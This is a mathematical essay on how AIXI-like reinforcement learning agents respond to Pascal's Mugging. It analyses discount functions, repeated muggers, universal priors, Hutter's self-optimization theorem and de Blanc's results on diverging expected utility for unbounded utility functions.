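The agent gives up the stake in the current cycle, so it costs $c\,\gamma_k$ in discounted reward. The promised gain is worth $g$ times the sum of all later discounts, $\Gamma_{k+1}$. The agent therefore pays when

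$$p\,g\,\Gamma_{k+1} > c\,\gamma_k, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{c}{g}\cdot\frac{\gamma_k}{\Gamma_{k+1}}.$$

This rule treats the offer as a single bet and ignores anything the agent might learn from the outcome and use later. It depends only on the ratio of the stake to the gain, so multiplying every reward by a million doesn't change the decision.

The second fraction compares the weight of the current cycle with the total weight of all later cycles. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, lists a closely related ratio, $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$, for several discounts and calls it the quasi-horizon. Subtracting 1, for the current cycle, gives the weight of the later cycles relative to the current one. With a geometric discount factor of 0.99, the quasi-horizon is 100, so the later cycles together count 99 times as much as the current one.

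Take a stake of 0.1 and a promised gain of 0.5 per cycle, so that $c/g$ is 0.2. The agent pays if $p$ is above these thresholds:

| Discount | Threshold | Cycle 100 | Cycle 10,000 | Cycle 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.99$ | $0.2(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Quadratic, $1/(k(k+1))$ | $0.2/k$ | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 0.0000002 |
| None, lifetime $m$ = 1,000,100 | $0.2/(m-k)$ | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 | 0.002 |

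Hutter's quadratic discount is a slightly simpler variant of $1/k^2$, which also gives a threshold of about $0.2/k$. Under geometric discounting, the agent is equally hard to tempt at every age. An agent with a fixed lifetime is easiest to tempt when it is young, and no promise could make it pay in its last cycle. Under quadratic discounting, the agent becomes easier to tempt as it ages because its threshold approaches zero.

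A threat works the same way, with $g$ as the reward per cycle that the agent would lose by refusing. An agent that earns 0.9 per cycle can lose much more than it can gain. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a stake of 0.1, it needs a probability of about 0.01 to give up the stake for a promise of the maximum reward, but only about 0.001 to give it up to avoid losing all its reward.

The mugger's best offer combines a promise with a threat: the agent gets 1 in every later cycle if it pays and 0 if it refuses. Since $g$ can't exceed 1, this agent refuses every offer for which $p$ is below about one in a thousand. In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, Pascal has unbounded utility and doesn't discount, and he hands over his wallet at a probability of one in 10 quadrillion. Under quadratic discounting, an agent offered 0.5 per cycle for a stake of 0.1 would also pay at that probability, but only after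 2 quadrillion cycles, or about 63 million years at one cycle per second.

### Longer promises and later ones

The mugger gains very little by naming a huge number of cycles. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 0.5 per cycle for the next 100 cycles is worth about 31 units of current reward. For 500 cycles it is worth 49.2, and for 3^^^^3 cycles it is worth 49.5, an increase of less than one percent.

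Under quadratic discounting, the limit grows with the agent's age. In cycle $k$, a gain of $g$ per cycle for the next $n$ cycles is worth $g \cdot kn/(k+n+1)$ in units of current reward, which can't exceed $gk$. In its thousandth cycle, the agent values an extra 0.5 per cycle at about 250 units if it lasts 1,000 cycles and at 500 if it lasts forever, so extending the promise beyond 1,000 cycles can only about double its value. The agent would value either promise more highly if it were made 1,000 cycles later.

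The choice of discount makes a much bigger difference to promises about the distant future, which suit a mugger well because the agent can't see them fail for a long time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a gain of 0.5 per cycle that starts after a delay of more than about 617 cycles isn't worth a stake of 0.1, even if the agent is certain to receive it. With the quadratic discount, an agent in its thousandth cycle would still give up that stake for the same gain, if it were certain, starting nearly 5 million cycles later.

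*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses a version of the effective horizon that covers all but a chosen share of the remaining discount weight. If that share is one percent, the horizon is 459 cycles for a geometric discount of 0.99 and about 99 times the agent's age for a discount of $1/k^2$.

Some discounts give the agent an even longer horizon. In his discussion of AIXI's horizon, Hutter considers giving cycle $k$ a weight of $2^{-K(k)}$, where $K(k)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $k$. The effective horizon then grows faster than any computable function. A mugger could lengthen the delay by any computable rule as the agent ages, and an old enough agent would still value the delayed promise more than half as much as an immediate one.

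### The horizon that helps against muggers hurts the theorem

A short, fixed horizon makes the agent ignore remote promises and gives it a threshold that never falls, but it also makes the agent refuse tests that would have been worthwhile in the long run. This is why Hutter's result for ergodic processes fails under geometric discounting, as the previous section explained. Hutter also points out that every fixed horizon is too short for some task. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

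Geometric discounting by a factor of $\gamma$ per cycle makes sense if the agent survives each cycle with probability $\gamma$. But this factor sets a time scale that is unrelated to the problems the agent will face. Hutter prefers power discounts such as $1/k^2$, which make the agent's horizon grow with its age. He compares this to people, who at the age of $k$ years usually don't plan for more than perhaps the next $k$ years.

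The theorem needs that growing horizon, which also makes ever smaller probabilities worth a small payment. If a story keeps a fixed positive probability, however small, that probability will eventually exceed the threshold of $0.2/k$. The agent then becomes willing to pay because it has more future reward to gain from the same small chance, not because it believes the mugger more.

The two facts are compatible because the stake also becomes less important. For an agent with the quadratic discount, a stake of 0.1 in cycle 1,000,000 is about one ten-millionth of the most discounted reward it could earn from then on. An agent that loses this stake to a liar is still almost exactly optimal by the theorem's standard. So the theorem can hold even when the agent accepts an offer that most people would call a mugging.

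*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) simulates the effect of a growing horizon on a simpler agent that already knows its environment. Power discounting, which produces a growing horizon, affected when the agent chose to collect distant rewards. The experiment did not include a mugger, but it confirmed that the choice of discount can change an agent's behavior.

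Other agents can have guarantees without a growing horizon. Kim and Lee extend their results from geometric discounts to discounts that decay even faster, and all of these have bounded effective horizons. Their agent explores by occasionally acting at random, so it doesn't need a long future to justify a test. This would be an odd way to resist a mugger, though, because an agent that sometimes picks any available action will sometimes hand over the money, however unlikely it thinks the promise is.

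### When the stake is everything

So far the agent has risked a small part of one cycle's reward. Suppose instead that the mugger wants something it needs in order to earn any reward at all. If he is honest, it will earn the maximum of 1 in every later cycle, and if he is lying it will earn 0 forever. An agent that now earns $b$ per cycle compares

$$p \cdot 1 \cdot \Gamma_{k+1} \quad\text{with}\quad b \cdot \Gamma_{k+1}.$$

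For simplicity, this comparison leaves out the current cycle's reward. The discounts cancel, so the agent pays if $p$ is greater than $b$. If it earns half the maximum reward, it won't stake its future unless it thinks the mugger is more likely than not to be honest. This strong protection holds no matter how far ahead the agent looks.

The same rule gives almost no protection to an agent that earns a millionth of the maximum reward. Such an agent will risk all its future reward on any chance better than one in a million of earning the maximum forever. It will accept an even smaller chance when less is at stake. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would give up one cycle's reward for a chance of about one in 100 million.

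In an intermediate case, an agent that earns 0.5 would lose only one percent of its later reward by trusting a liar. It pays if $p$ is above about one percent, again at any discount. Looking further ahead makes paying more attractive only when the promised gain lasts longer than the loss.

In *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant suggests that the designer of an artificial agent can essentially prevent Pascal's Mugging by choosing a bounded utility function. Another replies with a common complaint, that the bounds are arbitrary and the mugging still works if they are wide enough. The second participant is right if ordinary life takes up only a tiny part of the range. For example, if a designer multiplies the maximum reward by a million to leave room for wonderful outcomes but doesn't change everyday rewards, the agent will ordinarily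 earn a millionth of the maximum.

### A mugging designed for bounded utility

A LessWrong post from December 2012 gave a different example of how a bounded agent might pay. In it, utility depends on years of enjoyable life and has an upper limit of 100. A billion years is worth 80, a googol years (10^100) is worth 99, and 4^^^^4 years is worth almost 100. An agent with this utility function would refuse a mugger who offers a tiny chance of 4^^^^4 years, because he can add only a few units to an already good life.

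But suppose someone has actually lived for 4^^^^4 years, in a universe that can support far more. Their life is already worth almost 100 units, so five dollars can add very little utility. A stranger then claims that they are only a billion years old and living in a convincing simulation, and offers to extend their life to a googol years for five dollars. If he is telling the truth, they would gain 19 units. The author argued that someone who really had this utility function would want to pay. In the paying rule, the stake is now tiny compared with the gain.

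The author worried less about an actual mugger than about the agent's own ideas. An agent that always maximizes expected utility can invent far-fetched schemes and spend its resources on them.

A long and happy life alone doesn't put AIXI in this position. Each cycle has its own maximum reward, and past rewards don't affect the agent's decision because they are the same whatever it does next. One commenter on the post suggested a similar approach, a utility function that counts only future events and always has the full 100 units at stake, but admitted that it looked like an ugly hack. For an agent that adds up its rewards, ignoring the past follows from the arithmetic. Claiming that the agent's past was an illusion doesn't help the mugger either, since AIXI discounts by the number of cycles it has been through, which he can't change.

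Another commenter objected that counting only the future leads to procrastination. If the next 50 healthy years were worth 90 of the 100 units, everything afterwards would be worth only 10, and someone might dump toxic waste at home as long as the illness came late enough. Others replied that the discounting causes the problem. An agent that restarts its discount curve every year may keep putting off the same unpleasant job, unless the curve is geometric. Hutter's agent avoids this because the discount for each cycle is fixed in advance.

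Another suggestion was to spread the utility over many scales, from a normal human lifespan to numbers too large to write down, so that each scale has a noticeable share. The author was sympathetic but saw a drawback. Beings who had reached one of the higher levels might spend nearly all their resources looking for a way out of a simulation, with no evidence that they were in one, and only a tiny fraction on enjoying themselves. He thought he would probably accept this on reflection, since even that fraction would be vast by present standards.

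### Does Solomonoff's theorem make the promise less believable?

One commenter on the post thought that Solomonoff induction would make huge payouts improbable fast enough to cancel their utility. The author replied, much as Yudkowsky had argued, that the program needed to describe a payout grows far too slowly with the payout's size for that, even if utility rises only with the logarithm of the number of years.

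The commenter then made a subtler argument. Once the mugger has named his number, every program that fits the agent's observations has to produce that number, so the bits needed to specify it cancel out. Let $B$ be the part of a program that makes the offer and keeps the promise, and $C$ a part that only makes the offer. The probability that the mugger will deliver is then roughly

$$2^{-(\ell(B)-\ell(C))},$$

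where $\ell$ is the length in bits. This doesn't depend on $n$ at all. The commenter took that to be absurd, because Solomonoff proved that his method learns an accurate model of its environment, and concluded that the honest program must be longer than the author had assumed.

The author's argument is stronger than the commenter's. Solomonoff's theorem shows that, for any fixed environment, predictions become accurate after enough observations, but the number needed depends on the environment. The commenter uses a different environment for each $n$ and always considers it just after the offer, before any promise could have been kept or broken. The theorem doesn't rule out giving all these promises the same probability at that point. The honest program also clearly exists, since it only has to read a number, make the offer, wait for the answer and then print "FUN" that many times.

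He did concede that a world in which someone offers $X$ years already contains a description of $X$, and that in some of these worlds the agent gets the $X$ years even if it refuses. Refusing therefore also becomes more attractive as $X$ grows.

When rewards are bounded, the value of the mugger's promise eventually stops growing, so a probability that doesn't shrink as the promise grows is less dangerous. Suppose that keeping the promise takes 20 more bits than merely making it, and that the agent gets nothing extra if it refuses. Then the probability $p$ that the mugger keeps the promise is about one in a million, however much the mugger promises. With a stake of 0.1 and a gain of 0.5 per cycle, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 refuses. An agent with the quadratic discount refuses before about cycle 210,000 and accepts after that.

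## Does the agent stop paying a mugger who never delivers?

Suppose an agent covered by Hutter's theorem pays the mugger, gets nothing, and receives the same offer from the same man in the next cycle. It soon stops believing him, but it may keep paying him long after that, and the longer its life, the more often it pays.

### A mugger who returns in every cycle

This example uses an invented prior to keep the arithmetic simple. The agent lives for $m$ cycles, and the mugger asks for money in each one. Refusing earns a reward of 0.5 and paying earns 0.4, so paying loses 0.1. The agent assigns probability one half to the mugger never delivering. It spreads the other half over worlds in which he eventually does. In world $k$, the $k$-th payment brings a reward of 1 in every later cycle.

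The weight of world $k$ is proportional to $1/k^2$. The sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \cdots$ equals $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.645, so the weight is $0.5/(1.645\,k^2)$, or about $0.304/k^2$. The agent therefore initially assigns a probability of about 30 percent to the first payment working and 0.3 percent to the tenth.

The theorem applies only if some sequence of policies is self-optimizing for all these worlds. In one such sequence, the policy for lifetime $m$ pays about $\sqrt{m}$ times at the start and then stops if nothing has happened. Against a fraud, it loses $0.1\sqrt{m}$ in total, or $0.1/\sqrt{m}$ per cycle, which goes to zero as $m$ grows. In world $k$, it reaches the reward if $\sqrt{m}$ is at least $k$. It then loses nothing compared with an agent that knew the truth, which would also have to make $k$ payments.

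The Bayes agent must therefore be self-optimizing too, and one can work out what it does. If it is going to pay at all, it should pay early, because the reward then lasts longer. So it pays in every cycle from the start, and the only question is when it gives up. The $k$-th payment has a probability of $0.304/k^2$ of bringing an extra 0.5 in each of the roughly $m$ cycles that remain. It costs 0.1 if no earlier payment has worked, which has a probability of about one half. The agent makes the payment if

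$$\frac{0.304}{k^2}\cdot 0.5\,m \;>\; 0.1 \cdot 0.5, \qquad\text{or}\qquad k < 1.74\sqrt{m}.$$

An agent with a lifetime of 10,000 cycles therefore pays a fraud about 174 times, and one with a lifetime of 1,000,000 cycles pays about 1,740 times. (Without the rounding in the formula, the numbers are 172 and 1,741.) The average loss per cycle falls from about 0.0017 to 0.00017. As the agent's lifetime increases, the number of payments and the total loss grow without limit, but the fraction of cycles in which it pays approaches zero.

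Self-optimization here requires the number of payments to keep growing. An agent that always gave up after 1,000 payments would miss the reward in the world where the 1,001st payment works, and it would lose nearly 0.5 per cycle there however long it lived. So the theorem limits the average loss but not the number of payments. It also doesn't constrain what the agent does in the first encounter, since a single payment adds only $0.1/m$ to the average loss.

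The agent takes longer to stop paying here when the promised reward is larger, as one of the LessWrong commenters guessed. With a stake of $c$ and a promised gain of $g$ per cycle, the agent pays about $\sqrt{0.608\,(g/c)\,m}$ times, so quadrupling the gain doubles the number of payments. A mugger who asks for a quarter of the stake also gets twice as many payments, but collects half as much in total.

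### The agent disbelieves him long before it stops

After 100 failed payments, the agent with a lifetime of 10,000 cycles has learned almost everything it can about the mugger and is 99.4 percent sure that he is a fraud. It gives the next payment about a 1 in 17,000 chance of working. It still pays, because success would bring an extra 0.5 in each of the remaining 9,899 cycles. That makes the expected gain about 0.29, while the payment costs only 0.1.

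The agent's beliefs are bounded much more tightly than its payments. Hutter (2007) shows in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that a Bayesian predictor in a deterministic world can give a total probability of at most $\ln(1/w)$, over all time, to things that don't happen, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true world. Here the true world is the fraud, which has a weight of one half, so the limit is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the agent added up the probability of success it assigned before each payment, the total could not exceed this limit, even over an endless series of failures.

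In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter also proves that a Solomonoff predictor makes only finitely many errors in a computable world if a predictor that knows the true probabilities does. If the mugger never delivers, the predictor that knows this always predicts no reward and makes no errors. A Solomonoff predictor that watched someone else pay the mugger would therefore wrongly predict a reward only finitely many times. This result does not limit how many times an agent pays, because an agent can correctly predict that a payment will probably fail and still make it.

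### Which agents stop for good?

The agents in the example have fixed lifetimes, so each one eventually stops paying. An agent that lives forever and uses the quadratic discount from the previous section never stops, though its payments become less frequent. It waits until the stake is small compared with the reward still ahead, and makes its $n$-th payment at around cycle $0.66\,n^2$. If the mugger never delivers, the agent makes its 100th payment at around cycle 6,600 and its 1,000th at around cycle 660,000.

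With a geometric discount factor of 0.99, the agent stops paying. Under the paying rule, it pays only if the probability of success is at least about 0.002, and the probability falls below that after the 17th payment, so it never pays again. If the 18th payment would have worked, the agent misses half of the available reward for the rest of its life. Most people would want the agent to refuse the mugger firmly, but this refusal is also why it fails to be self-optimizing.

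### How long is the long run?

No single rate of convergence could hold for every world in the example. Suppose the 1,000th payment would bring the reward. An agent with a lifetime of 10,000 cycles gives up after 172 payments and loses about 0.44 per cycle compared with the best policy. It would need a lifetime of about 330,000 cycles to pay often enough to reach the reward, or about 330 billion cycles if the millionth payment were the one that worked.

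The general bound is even weaker, because Lemma 1 divides by the prior weight of the true world, which multiplies the bound by about $2^K$. The bound alone doesn't show whether this factor comes from a crude proof and real agents do much better.

Suppose the mugger is either a fraud or honest, and that paying an honest mugger once brings a reward of 1 in every later cycle. If the world in which he is honest has weight $w$, an agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles tests him only if $0.5\,w\,m$ is greater than about 0.1, so $m$ must exceed about $0.2/w$. For $w = 2^{-100}$, this is $2.5 \times 10^{29}$ cycles, or about 8 trillion years at a billion cycles per second. If the mugger is honest, an agent with a slightly shorter lifetime loses a total of about $0.1/w$, which is almost exactly the maximum loss under Lemma 1.

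Prediction is much easier than acting. With the universal prior, Hutter's bound on a predictor's total error is $K \ln 2$, or about 69 for a world of 100 bits. (For random worlds, he measures the error by the squared differences between the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities.) So the predictor's bound grows in proportion to the complexity of the world, while the agent's doubles with every extra bit. A forecaster finds out whether it rained whatever the forecast was, but an agent that refuses the mugger doesn't find out what paying would have done.

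Because of this difference, the choice of universal machine also matters far more for the agent than for the predictor. If another machine needs 50 more bits to describe the true world, the limit on the predictor's total error rises by about 35, while the agent's limit grows by a factor of $2^{50}$, or about a quadrillion.

A fraud may be simple to describe, but $K$ counts everything needed to describe the whole environment, including whatever else the agent will see and do there. The guarantee may therefore be useless for any realistic lifetime. The agent can still do much better than the guarantee requires. In the main example, where the rival policy pays $\sqrt{m}$ times, Lemma 1 bounds the Bayes agent's loss against a fraud over 10,000 cycles at about 39 units, and the actual loss is about 17.

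### "This time is different"

A mugger who has broken many promises can always say that this time is different, and his claim is consistent with everything the agent has seen. In the example, each failed payment rules out only the world in which that payment was supposed to work. All the worlds in which a later payment works remain possible.

How believable the claim is depends on the prior. Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that an event has a fixed but unknown chance of happening, and that all values of this chance are equally likely at first. Under these assumptions, after $n$ observations without an exception, the next one is an exception with probability $1/(n+2)$. Laplace believed that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, so he put the probability that it would fail to rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215.

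Laplace's rule would serve a victim of this mugger badly. After 99 broken promises, it gives only an even chance that the next 100 will all be broken. However often the mugger fails, it also assigns zero probability to his never delivering, because its prior puts no weight on a delivery probability of exactly zero. Hutter discusses the same problem with the hypothesis that all ravens are black. One remedy is to put half of the prior weight on there being no exceptions at all. After $n$ observations without an exception, the probability that the next one is an exception is then $1/(n+2)^2$, which is close to what the agent in the worked example believes.

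The universal prior needs no special remedy, since a short program can produce "nothing" forever. But it never quite rules out an exception either. Let $x$ be a binary sequence, and let $M(\bar x_n \mid x_{<n})$ be the probability that its $n$-th symbol breaks with the sequence, given all the symbols before it. Hutter proves that

$$2^{-K(n)} \;\lesssim\; M(\bar x_n \mid x_{<n}) \;\lesssim\; 2^{\,2Km(x_{1:n})-K(n)},$$

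where $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor", and $Km(x_{1:n})$ is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with the first $n$ symbols. If every symbol has been the same, this length stays below a constant, and the two sides agree up to a constant factor. The probability of an exception after $n$ uniform observations is then roughly $2^{-K(n)}$.

The proof of the lower bound shows why past failures never rule out the mugger's excuse. Given any program that reproduces the agent's observations so far, we can put a short routine in front of it that runs the program until just before step $n$ and then prints something else. The new program fits the past equally well and is longer only by the bits needed to specify $n$, plus a constant. So every explanation of the mugger's failures has a counterpart in which this time is different. Hutter's routine halts after the exception,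 but one that keeps printing a reward of 1 needs only a fixed number of extra bits. The same construction works if the routine counts payments instead of days.

The size of the penalty depends on how simple $n$ is. Most numbers around a million have no description much shorter than their 20 binary digits. But $2^{20}$, which is 1,048,576, can be described by the number 20 and the instruction to raise 2 to that power. Leaving out the constants, specifying 20 takes about 9 bits, so an exception at $2^{20}$ is at least about 2,000 times as probable as one at a typical number nearby. Hutter calls such numbers "magic numbers" and notes that the universal prior assigns a higher probability to doom on day $2^{20}$ than on a comparable random day. An agent that has refused the mugger for thousands of cycles may therefore become willing to pay him again when the count reaches a power of two.

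Hutter admits that this looks odd, but he does not think it is completely absurd. For example, people expected software to fail on 1 January 2000, and the number of cells in an early human embryo follows the powers of two. The probabilities of an exception also have a finite sum, so the spikes can't be too high too often. Observers rarely know how many days the sun has risen or how many ravens people have seen, and averaging over the possible counts smooths out the spikes. Averaging helps AIXI less because it knows which cycle it is in, although it may not know how many people the mugger approached before.

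The universal prior's weight on a delivery at the $k$-th payment also falls more slowly with $k$ than the weight in the worked example. Hutter gives an upper limit on $K(n)$ of about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2 \log n$ bits, so the weight can't fall much faster than $1/(k (\log k)^2)$. The next table shows how many times the agent pays a fraud under different priors on later deliveries, with the fraud's weight still at one half and the stake and promised reward unchanged.

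| Weight of delivery on the $k$-th payment | Payments, $m$ = 10,000 | Payments, $m$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Halves with each $k$ | 15 | 22 |
| Proportional to $1/k^2$ | 172 | 1,741 |
| Proportional to $1/(k(\log_2(k+1))^2)$ | about 380 | about 15,000 |

With the slowest decline, the average loss falls only from about 0.004 to 0.0015 when the lifetime grows a hundredfold. It still goes to zero, as the theorem requires, but an agent with weights like these would keep paying the mugger for a very long time.

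A mugger can't keep collecting forever from an agent with a fixed threshold, even if he gives a new reason each time that the agent has never seen fail. All of his reasons count toward the same limit, $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the weight the agent initially gives to a world of empty promises. Suppose he always promises a reward in the very next cycle, and the agent pays whenever it thinks the probability of receiving the reward is at least 0.002. If $w$ is one half, he can collect at most about 340 payments, whatever he says. If the world of empty promises takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 340,000. There is no such limit for an agent whose threshold keeps falling.

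### When the mugger comes only once

In the original thought experiments, the mugger doesn't come back. An agent may then be self-optimizing whether it pays or refuses, provided it can recover from losing the stake.

If AIXI hands over the money, it has still chosen the action with the highest expected reward under its own prior. But *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every individual environment, and appealing to the prior does little to answer someone who thinks the prior is the problem.

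When AIXI starts, it has almost nothing to go on except its prior. Hutter concedes that predictions from very short sequences can be arbitrary, because they depend on the choice of universal machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an extreme example for an agent that cares only about its first $m$ cycles. On a specially built universal machine, every program begins with a string of bits that determines which of the agent's actions are flipped before they reach the environment. The agent doesn't know the string, and all strings are equally likely, so it expects the same reward from every action. Whether it pays the mugger depends only on how it breaks ties. The construction no longer works if the agent has a longer horizon and the machine stays the same.

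The usual reply is that the agent already has relevant experience when a stranger claims magic powers. An agent that has lived among people has seen many promises kept and broken, and has probably noticed that people who ask for money in exchange for something incredible rarely deliver. These observations are evidence about the new offer, even if the agent has never met this man.

Some commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* doubted that such experience applies. One pointed out that the mugger claims not to be an ordinary person, so facts about ordinary people may not carry over to him if he is telling the truth. But if he isn't, he has told an outrageous lie for profit and deserves less trust than a random stranger. AIXI doesn't have to decide whether he is an ordinary person, because its mixture includes both programs that model him like everyone else and programs that use extra bits to make an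 exception for him.

Hutter's theory of prediction supports the reply. He suggests treating everything the agent already knows as the beginning of the sequence it has to predict. The number of errors still to come then depends on how much of the true world remains unexplained, rather than on its full complexity. For example, suppose an agent repeatedly sees the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The general bound allows about a million errors. But after the first picture, a better bound allows only a small constant number, since the agent just has to guess that the picture will repeat. Similarly, by the time the mugger arrives, an experienced agent has already made the errors needed to acquire most of its knowledge of the world.

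No amount of experience lowers the agent's probability of an exception below the limit set by the twin programs. After a very simple life of a million uneventful cycles, and ignoring the unknown constants, the probability that this moment is the exception is typically between about one in 400 million and one in a million. That is far below the 0.002 threshold for an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, so that agent refuses. At the same age, the threshold for an agent with the quadratic discount is one in 5 million, which is inside the range, so that agent could pay or refuse.

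For a simple history like this one, even the agent with the quadratic discount will refuse in most cycles once it is old enough. The probabilities of an exception add up to a finite number over all cycles, whereas the agent's thresholds of $0.2/k$ add up to infinity, so the probability can exceed the threshold in only a vanishing share of cycles. Those cycles tend to be ones whose numbers are simple to describe. For a complicated history, Hutter's upper bound is too weak to guarantee this, because it contains the factor $2^{2Km}$. An agent that has seen a million bits of irregular detail has good reason to doubt the mugger, but no theorem here usefully limits how strongly it believes him.

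One commenter pointed out that a program based on AIXI had learned to play a version of Pac-Man without getting stuck on the possibility of losing 2,000,000 points, when it had never lost more than 100. This is weak evidence about AIXI itself, because a practical program uses a far smaller set of hypotheses and may have no way to represent such a loss.

Experience can also make a mugger more believable. Another exchange in the comments concerned a man who threatens to destroy a city with a nuclear bomb unless he gets a dollar. The victim can check whether the button under the man's finger is a plastic toy. If it looks real, even a small probability that he can carry out the threat may justify paying, and doing so would not be a failure of reasoning. Similarly, a mugger who first performed a few miracles would be more believable than one who only described them.

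## What happens if rewards are unbounded?

Every guarantee so far has relied on a maximum reward, but Yudkowsky's original mugging requires an agent without one. If such an agent combines the universal prior with a computable, unbounded utility function, it can't compare paying the mugger with refusing, because the sums that define the two expected utilities don't converge. Hutter's theorem can also fail when the sums are finite.

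### De Blanc's two theorems

The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considered a very simple agent. Its environment is an unknown function that takes a whole number, the agent's action, and returns another, the agent's observation. The agent has tried finitely many actions and knows their results. It is now considering an action $k$ that it hasn't tried, with expected utility

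$$\sum_f p(f)\,U(f(k)).$$

Here $f$ ranges over the agent's hypotheses about the environment, $p(f)$ is the probability of $f$, and $U(f(k))$ is the utility of the observation that $f$ predicts.

De Blanc assumes that the hypotheses include every computable function that matches the known results, and that each has a probability above some positive limit that a computer can calculate from the function's program. The universal prior meets this condition because a program's length sets a minimum for its weight. De Blanc also assumes that the utility function's absolute value is at least as large as some unbounded computable function, which is true of any unbounded computable utility function. Under these assumptions, the expected utility sum does not converge. Since a bounded utility function always has a finite expectation, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly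 when it is bounded.

This agent has no future to plan for, but *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act in cycles, as AIXI does. The utility function depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. It need not be computable, but a program must be able to compute, from the beginning of a sequence, a lower bound on utility that holds whatever follows, and there must be no limit to how large these bounds can get. For example, suppose the utility is the number of cycles before a bell first rings, or 0 if it never rings. Once the bell has rung, the utility is certain, and until then it could still be any number above the cycles already past.

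If utility is unbounded above in this sense, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it is unbounded both above and below, as it would be for an agent open to promises and threats of any size, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

De Blanc thinks his most questionable assumption may be that utility depends only on perceptions. He compares it to assuming that a person cares about their perception of their family and not about the family itself. This is a fair objection to applying the theorem to people, but the assumption fits an AIXI with unbounded rewards because AIXI's rewards are part of its perceptions.

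### Utilities that outgrow every computable function

De Blanc's proof constructs hypotheses whose utility grows faster than their probability shrinks. It uses a relative of Tibor Radó's 1962 Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. If all programs are numbered in order, $B(x)$ is the largest number that any program up to number $x$ prints when given the input $k$, ignoring programs that never halt.

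We first show that $B$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Suppose $B$ exceeded some computable function only finitely many times. Adding a large enough constant to that function would give a computable function $F$ that is larger than $B$ everywhere. Stephen Kleene proved that a program can use its own number in the list, so there is a program, number $p$, that computes and prints $F(p)$. Then $B(p)$ is at least $F(p)$, which contradicts $F$ being larger than $B$ everywhere.

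The next step builds a hypothesis about the environment from each program $n$. This hypothesis returns the known result for every action the agent has already tried. For any other action, it runs program $n$ on the input $k$, then searches for an observation whose utility has an absolute value at least as large as the number the program printed. If program $n$ halts, the search always succeeds, because utility is unbounded. Writing this hypothesis as a program is mechanical, so a computer can calculate the lower bound on its probability.

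Let $1/q(x)$ be the smallest of these lower limits for the hypotheses built from programs up to number $x$. Since $q$ is computable, $B(x)$ exceeds $q(x)$ infinitely often. Whenever it does, the program that printed $B(x)$ gives a hypothesis with a utility of at least $B(x)$ in absolute value and a probability of at least $1/q(x)$, so their product is at least 1 in absolute value. The sum therefore has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, so it cannot converge.

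The 2009 proof applies the same idea to whole histories. Each environment reproduces the agent's past perceptions, continues with perceptions that guarantee an enormous utility, and then repeats a single perception forever. Some calculations of the guaranteed utility may never finish, so de Blanc finds suitable perceptions by running the calculation on every possible string in parallel, for more and more steps.

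Discounting doesn't help if a single reward can be any size. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward in the next cycle loses only one percent of its value, however large it is. One commenter on LessWrong suggested that the 2009 paper could be an argument for discounting future rewards, but discounting works only when each cycle also has a maximum reward. The total reward is then bounded, as it is for Hutter's agent.

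### Does the result depend on a technicality?

A LessWrong post, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, tried to construct an unbounded utility function with a finite expectation. Its utility function is $U(n) = n$. Its hypotheses are $f_1, f_2, f_3, \ldots$, where $f_i$ has probability $3/4^i$ and never returns more than $2^i$. The expected utility is then at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \frac{3}{4^i}\cdot 2^i = 3\left(\frac12+\frac14+\frac18+\cdots\right) = 3.$$

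The arithmetic is correct, but de Blanc's theorem applies to an agent that must consider every computable function that fits the data. One commenter described a function missing from the list, which agrees with $f_4$ on every action the agent has tried but returns quite different values for all the others. Both functions fit the observations so far, so an agent that considers $f_4$ must also consider the other. The author accepted this and added a note to the post.

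Another commenter warned that it is easy to "oversell" de Blanc's result. The theorem requires a computable lower bound on a program's probability, even when nobody knows whether the program will ever produce an answer. The commenter found this constraint strange, but AIXI's prior satisfies it, since one can measure a program's length without running it.

Nor does the divergence depend on programs that might never halt. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* describes a simpler family. Each program reproduces everything the agent has observed, calculates m^^^m for some number $m$, and then simulates that many long, happy lives. Specifying $m$ takes about $\log_2 m$ bits and the rest of the program takes a fixed number, $C$, so the prior weight is about $2^{-C}/m$. If utility is proportional to the number of happy lives, the sum over the family is proportional to

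$$\sum_m \frac{2^{-C}}{m}\; m\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow m,$$

where the arrows are another way of writing m^^^m. Even if $C$ is a million bits, the terms soon become enormous, because the third already contains 3^^^3.

This argument applies to an agent that cares about other people, even those it never perceives, so it is closer to Yudkowsky's original case. The argument assumes that lives simulated by such a program would be real. It also covers fewer utility functions than de Blanc's proof. If utility rose slowly enough with the number of lives, the sum over this family would be finite, but hypotheses based on the Busy Beaver function would still make the total diverge.

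### An agent that can't rank its options

The agent in Yudkowsky's thought experiment makes a bad decision by comparing two expected utilities, a comparison that the agent in de Blanc's theorems can't make.

If no outcome has negative utility, every policy has infinite expected utility. Paying the mugger, refusing him and burning the money are then equally good. His offer doesn't change this, because infinity plus any finite amount is still infinite. The problem exists before he makes the offer, because the agent's hypotheses already include programs with enormous payoffs. If utility is unbounded in both directions, the expected utilities are undefined, so the agent can't even treat its options as equally good.

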